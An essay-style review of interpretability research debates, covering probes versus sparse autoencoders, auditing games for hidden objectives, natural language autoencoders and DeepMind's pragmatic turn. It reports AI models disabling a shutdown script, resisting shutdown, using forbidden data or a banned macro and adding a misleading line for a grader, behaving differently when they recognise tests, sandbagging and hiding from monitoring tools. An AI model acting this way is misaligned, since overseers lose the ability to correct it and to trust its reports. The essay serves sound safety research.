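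Adding sparse probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from lowered the score slightly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions where they expected dense probes to do poorly: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and training data with up to half the labels flipped. Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language, sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

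In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe several advantages that shrank or disappeared when they improved the baseline. Most of their probes read only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text. When they let sparse probes read every token, the share of tasks on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when they built a baseline that could also read every token.

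A commenter on the post objected that even an ideal autoencoder might lose this comparison. The researchers had used the same layer for every task, but a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers, or only as a mixture of many simple features. A dense probe can work from weak clues, unlike a sparse one. Someone conceded in reply that the results matter little to people who want autoencoders only for discovering features, but said that a tool is substantially less useful in practice if it captures the model's own concepts and not the ones people want to detect.

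The two studies share authors, including Nanda, and use the same family of autoencoders for Gemma, so they are not fully independent. A probe that scores well on a prepared dataset may still fail on a model that is concealing something. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both helped, but they were fragile and missed cases.

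### Whether the dictionaries contain the right features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so when a probe fails, researchers cannot tell whether the autoencoder missed a feature or the model never had it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made artificial activations by adding together about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

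In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, all four autoencoders reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none. The choice of design therefore matters a great deal, at least on artificial data. Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

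Korznikov and colleagues also tested real models, using autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These did nearly as well as normal ones on three standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a latent is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. However, the constraint still allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the researchers froze the directions, probing held up but reconstruction and editing got clearly worse, so training the directions does help.

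These results raise problems for both camps. Engineers had been comparing autoencoders on benchmarks that a nearly random dictionary can pass. Olah and Jermyn had warned against trusting such metrics and proposed looking closely for structure instead. But the nearly random dictionaries also produced latents with coherent themes, such as words for kindness. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. Research on autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant from its fellows programme.

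### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical success for work on model internals used a much simpler tool. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and measured a rate of 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score might have reflected only how it behaves when it recognises one.

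Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between a model's activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations as it ran, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes a related experiment in which researchers suppressed a feature for "fake or suspicious content". In one scenario, the model was under pressure to build an accurate classifier and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In another, the model normally refused to manage a mine because it recognised the scenario as a test, but with the feature suppressed it kept production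 going while toxic runoff poisoned villagers.

The researchers established that the 0 percent score depended partly on the model recognising the test. The 8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not alter its activations. The system card also reports that, without intervention, the activity of such features only weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave. In every steering experiment, Sonnet 4.5 remained at least about as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

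That is useful by an engineer's standard because it corrected a measurement the company needed before a release. It less clearly passes Casper's test of beating the alternatives. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, which the system card also recommends.

### Finding what nobody has specified

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew a distinction from results like these. He said sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening inside a system and want hypotheses, but lose to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or manipulate. The probing studies support the second claim well. Supporting the first would require cases in which researchers used autoencoders to find something unexpected that other methods would have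 missed.

In DeepMind's project, Smith and colleagues were looking for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts when they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed the data before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder contributed to the dense probes' better performance. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using dense probes alone.

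Kantamneni and colleagues similarly discovered mislabeled sentences in a grammar dataset through one latent. They then found they could spot such problems without an autoencoder by checking which text most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and Engels still considered the autoencoder much easier to use, and thought the probe method would miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important.

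In a larger test at Anthropic in 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first wrote fictional documents about reward models, the systems that stand in for human raters during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks when they contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

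| Team | Access | What it found | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A latent for reward-model errors, which led to the fictional documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a latent for reward-model errors and the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Revealing phrases in the model's replies, then the documents | 10 |
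| 4 | The model's replies only | Fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours, and not the objective | More than 70 |

Team 1's result may be weaker evidence for autoencoders than it appears. A single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", inspected the active latents, and solved the puzzle in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the fictional documents came 20th among millions. The search did not use the model under investigation, so the latents may have been responding to the topic of the sentence rather than to anything hidden in the model.

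The comparison between teams is hard to interpret for other reasons. Team 3 had permission to use the weights but never did, and it finished in fewer researcher-hours than Team 2. Team 4 lacked both the training data and the internals, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed.

Autoencoders kept one advantage over semantic search, which usually failed when the query was an example of the strange behaviour, such as a reply that put chocolate in a recipe. The autoencoder latent for reward-model errors was active on such examples, and even on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle add real value to an audit, but that they would need more blind trials to be confident.

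*Diff Mining* (2026) later applied another simple competing method to the same model. The method uses differences in logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. The tokens it picked out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which belong to individual errors, and "AI", which points to what the errors have in common.

Nanda's summary is therefore too strong. Researchers have used autoencoders to find things they were not looking for, but in the cases where someone later tried a simpler method, it often worked too. These checks slightly favor the simpler methods, because the people running them already knew the answer. Even so, the clearest benefit of autoencoders so far is that they make some discoveries quicker and easier.

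### Explanations in ordinary English

Kantamneni later joined Anthropic and helped develop a different tool for discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with written English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, predicts the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of $\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because without this step some runs degenerated into garbled text.

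The researchers tested natural language autoencoders on the model from the auditing game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents with the tool could find the root cause without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. They revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model errors. This is further evidence against the first half of Nanda's summary, at least for autoencoders that were not trained on the documents that reveal the root cause. However, when agents could search only the part of the training data that contained those documents, they did well with search alone, and the new tool added nothing.

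Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders in audits before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoders' explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a programming shortcut) after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's own output did not mention that purpose.

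The tool is also relevant to the problem with Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to study Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On 10 of them, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed signs that the model suspected a test, and on seven of those 10, its output never mentioned the suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because nobody can directly observe what the model believes and because the tool detected less suspicion on the blackmail test than the model expressed.

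The main weakness is that the explanations contain false statements. They may quote sentences that are not in the prompt, or name a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, more than details. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it might also infer things that the activation does not contain. It is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript because it writes about 500 tokens per activation, while a linear probe needs almost no compute by comparison.

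Later papers suggest that the false statements are hard to eliminate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a monitor model had to pick the true explanation of an activation. When the alternatives were explanations of other activations, the monitor picked correctly in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true explanation with one to four claims falsified, it picked correctly only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's hypothesis is that training rewards text that distinguishes one activation from others, which a partly false description can still do. Auditors face the second, harder task, because they may need to know whether a specific claim, such as one about deception, is true.

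Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims with a set of extensions, some of which let the tool read several layers and positions at once. It also tested the tool on auditing tasks throughout training. Performance on every task improved at first, but on some it could fall with longer training, so a developer who watched only the reconstruction error might not know when to stop.

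## Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn and the defence of full understanding

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had tested sparse probes on harmful prompts announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Instead, it works directly on problems that could decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

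The team had been disappointed by ambitious interpretability, which aims at a full or nearly full understanding of how a network computes. It also thought models had become far more interesting to study. By 2025, models detected tests and exploited flaws in their reward systems, so researchers could observe in real systems behaviour they had once mostly theorised about.

### North Stars, proxy tasks and time limits

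A typical project starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI. Researchers can't measure progress on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that is measurable on today's models and should track the larger goal. One North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Its proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

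A proxy task is good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress toward the North Star. Even the Sonnet result needs care, because the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused the bad conduct instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers must check for it.

Some projects start from curiosity instead. Researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, in a setting where important behaviour is likely to appear. Then they look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once before moving on.

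One project that the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers came up with the task after forming the hypothesis, which the team's rules allow.

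Researchers try the simplest methods first, whatever the project. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they clarified in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its activations. Confusion may not explain such behaviour in every model, since another group found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification.

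In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as very good at qualitative insights but weak at complete or precise explanations. The team therefore chooses goals that do not depend on completeness. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, they want evidence about whether it was scheming or confused, rather than proof that a model is safe in general.

### The lesson of 2024

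The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping for a readable representation of any activation. It found designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but it couldn't say what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been a clear success, but nobody expected that or knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more from the experiment on harmful prompts, because the result contradicted a definite prediction. Later tests on synthetic data support the team's doubts about reconstruction scores. Olah and Jermyn had responded to similar doubts about metrics with careful description, whereas Google DeepMind looked for metrics more clearly connected to its goals.

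The team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't say that ambitious work is useless or should stop. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. The team recommends that the next researcher to enter the field work on a task related to safety, where it thinks they will probably do more good. That depends partly on how many people already do ambitious work, which the team finds hard to judge. It makes a stronger claim about evaluation, that ambitious work should also be judged by its results on tasks.

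The team credits Casper, among others, with making these points earlier, but the two standards differ. Casper asks whether a method does a practical job at least as well as the best alternative. The team considers that comparison crucial when a project contributes a method. When a project contributes an understanding of some behaviour, the proxy task can be a prediction that could be false, for instance that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, and it does not have to beat a rival method. By this standard, Anthropic's Dallas experiment is a good test of understanding, though a project on state capitals would still have to explain what it contributes to safety.

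### Whether understanding carries over to future models

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself rather than his team. He compares today's methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each give the programmer a little information and can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, may expose several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanism would help most where behaviour alone cannot settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

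Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it runs. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know which changes will break it.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit from 2022 with newer ones. In the earlier work, researchers traced how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the circuit left out the model's other main type of component entirely. Gao's team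 trained new models with very few connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model still performs the task. If they take the averages over examples of the task, the replaced parts can still carry information that those examples share. Gao's team averaged over the whole training text instead, which removes most of that information.

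The comparison is less impressive because the 2022 team had to explain an existing network, while Gao's team built networks that would be easier to explain. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his team could extend the technique to existing models. Simpler circuits also don't show that understanding carries over from one model to another. To show that, researchers would need to use an explanation of one model to predict something about a very different one. Gao hopes researchers could use a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

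The first commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible at all. If it means being able to answer any question about a model, a person would have to hold all the detail the model has learned from the world, which is too much for anyone. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, because a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes it false. Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but then they might as well call their work pragmatic. The commenter had become less optimistic about even this weaker goal, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one.

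This objection holds against the goal of complete understanding, but Gao's argument about durability requires only enough understanding to know why a particular safety method works. The commenter in fact liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems. DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. It concedes that basic science would be more reasonable if they did not, though it thinks researchers would struggle to know which findings would transfer.

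Another commenter gave a possibly better reason to continue ambitious work. Pragmatic tools are limited by the problem Segerie's post raised, that models trained against a tool may learn to hide from it. Deeper understanding might be harder to hide from, and it might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training against a warning sign, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

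### Whether anyone can plan a discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to how Google DeepMind chooses projects. In a comment on the post, he argued that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years.

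Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whom the team thanks for being right early about many of its points, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, so researchers who think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI should lean towards it. Ngo then distinguished engineering approaches, which try to make models safer, from scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He counted ambitious interpretability as scientific and feared that pragmatic work, though nominally engineering, might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah replied that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

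Ngo and Shah's underlying disagreement is about risk. Ngo accepts that engineering might reduce the danger, but thinks this would take luck and that engineering can also do harm. Shah agrees that any one community's work could backfire, but expects the work as a whole to help substantially. The examples of Newton and Darwin can't settle this, because they are two of the most successful scientists in history. A fair estimate would also have to count the curious people who found nothing.

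David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, made a similar historical argument. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when artisans sold spectacles that let people keep working as their eyesight failed. In 1609, Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and showed the senators ships that were fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

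One reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long struggled with the deepest questions of his time. Bau agreed and added to the essay that Galileo was interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. With this correction, the story supports curiosity guided by an important question, which is close to DeepMind's advice to explore where important behaviour is likely to appear. The remaining difference is the two-week deadline. Galileo got his answer quickly, but an equally good question about neural networks might take much longer.

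The best evidence for Ngo's side comes from DeepMind's own leading example, Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. According to the DeepMind post, Jack Lindsey's team began that work without a North Star, wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not especially helpful along the way. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant persona. DeepMind's team thinks the researchers might have got nowhere if they had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

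DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make. It thinks most researchers have neither and need stricter limits. This is plausible, but it means the strongest example supports checking discoveries against reality and provides little evidence for two-week deadlines.

### Whether to trust a proxy task

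A proxy task can also mislead. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases and fail against a model that lied strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to bring progress toward the North Star, and to change the task when that happens.

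In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger Yogesh thinks the problem is more fundamental, and describes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about a model and one for improving a chosen metric. In Yogesh's view, a researcher who tries to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because a better metric is easier to show to other people. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against methods that don't require it. The research that survives will be whatever outperformed the alternatives, whether or not it taught anyone anything.

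DeepMind's rules partly answer this, since a prediction that tests understanding doesn't have to beat a method that takes less effort. Yogesh's example, the natural language autoencoder, is also weaker than the argument. Yogesh says the tool gives no traceable account of how an explanation arose and may describe thoughts the model never had. Both faults are real, but the tool also helped Anthropic explain Claude's Russian replies. Yogesh's prediction about which research will survive is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what researchers will do when jobs and publications depend on results. But Yogesh offers no evidence for it beyond the autoencoder example.

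Gao argues that researchers who seek full understanding do have measurements of their own. One test replaces a network's real activations with values simulated from the written explanations of its features. If the explanations are right, the network should perform as well as before. Another test, called causal scrubbing, changes everything that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant and checks that performance holds. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the strict ones.

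These tests are better than reconstruction error because they measure whether an explanation is true of the network. As with reconstruction error, though, nobody knows what score would make an explanation good enough to rely on for safety. Gao also admits that researchers have little incentive to meet a stricter standard, because the result may look no more impressive than an older one, and few people want to publish that. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

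### How much time is left

The case for quick results has become stronger since these exchanges. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. DeepMind's team said that it particularly valued work that would be useful within two to five years, though it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Short timelines can also support ambitious interpretability. The commenter who worried about models hiding from tools suggested that AI might soon do much of the work of ambitious interpretability, and that human work now could prepare for this.

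### Proposals that combine the two

Orgad, Barez and colleagues try to give both camps a common standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. That goal may be safety, a more accurate model, or helping doctors know when to overrule a model.

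Orgad and colleagues rate research on its concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and its validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action helps. If the action changes a model's output, they want it compared with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model act like a memory that matches keys to stored values. Their paper ranks low on both scales, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts in models, and those editing methods rank high on both. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's point that nobody can know in advance which research will lead to such uses, and consider exploratory work necessary. Their standard is therefore more useful for judging finished research than for deciding how much exploration to fund.

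Transluce, an AI research organisation, proposes using one AI to understand another. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), written partly in reply to Nanda and Gao, criticises pragmatic work for neglecting how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and ambitious work for being indirect and perhaps impossible. It instead proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning about a model's internals.

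In Transluce's example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only that list has to predict what the model will do. After training on a large amount of web text, the system learns to answer users' questions about the model. The hope is that, with enough data and computing power, the assistant will understand the model completely and give people answers they can often check. Even if this works, a second neural network will have the complete understanding, and people will have to decide how far to trust it. The false statements that natural language autoencoders produce show why that could be difficult.

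A proposal from the company Goodfire would use interpretability while a model is still learning. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls the approach intentional design. Its example is a model trained on maths answers in pirate speech, which learns both the maths and the speech. To see what a text would teach the model, researchers calculate a score for each latent $j$ in a sparse autoencoder:

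$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{j,t}\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{g}_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $z_{j,t}$ is the latent's value at token $t$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient, which shows how changing the activation at that token would affect the training error. Latents with large scores indicate what the model would learn from the text. The aim is for the model to learn the maths without the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model still learns the style another way, but Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this.

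Goodfire also reports training a model with rewards from a probe that detects hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. To stop the model from learning to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training could not change. It reports that the method worked well over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

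The essay gives no figures for this result and describes the work as forthcoming. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it was founded to develop and apply interpretability and has raised money from investors to do so. An engineer would want to know whether better training data, which Google DeepMind calls an extremely strong baseline for work of this kind, would have done as well. Goodfire concedes that ordinary methods could solve the pirate example.

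If intentional design works, it could also make Amodei's "brain scan" less reliable, because developers would train models with the kind of tool they wanted to reserve for testing them. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones before release. It acknowledges that this offers limited protection if both sets of tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, as the most successful tools so far do.
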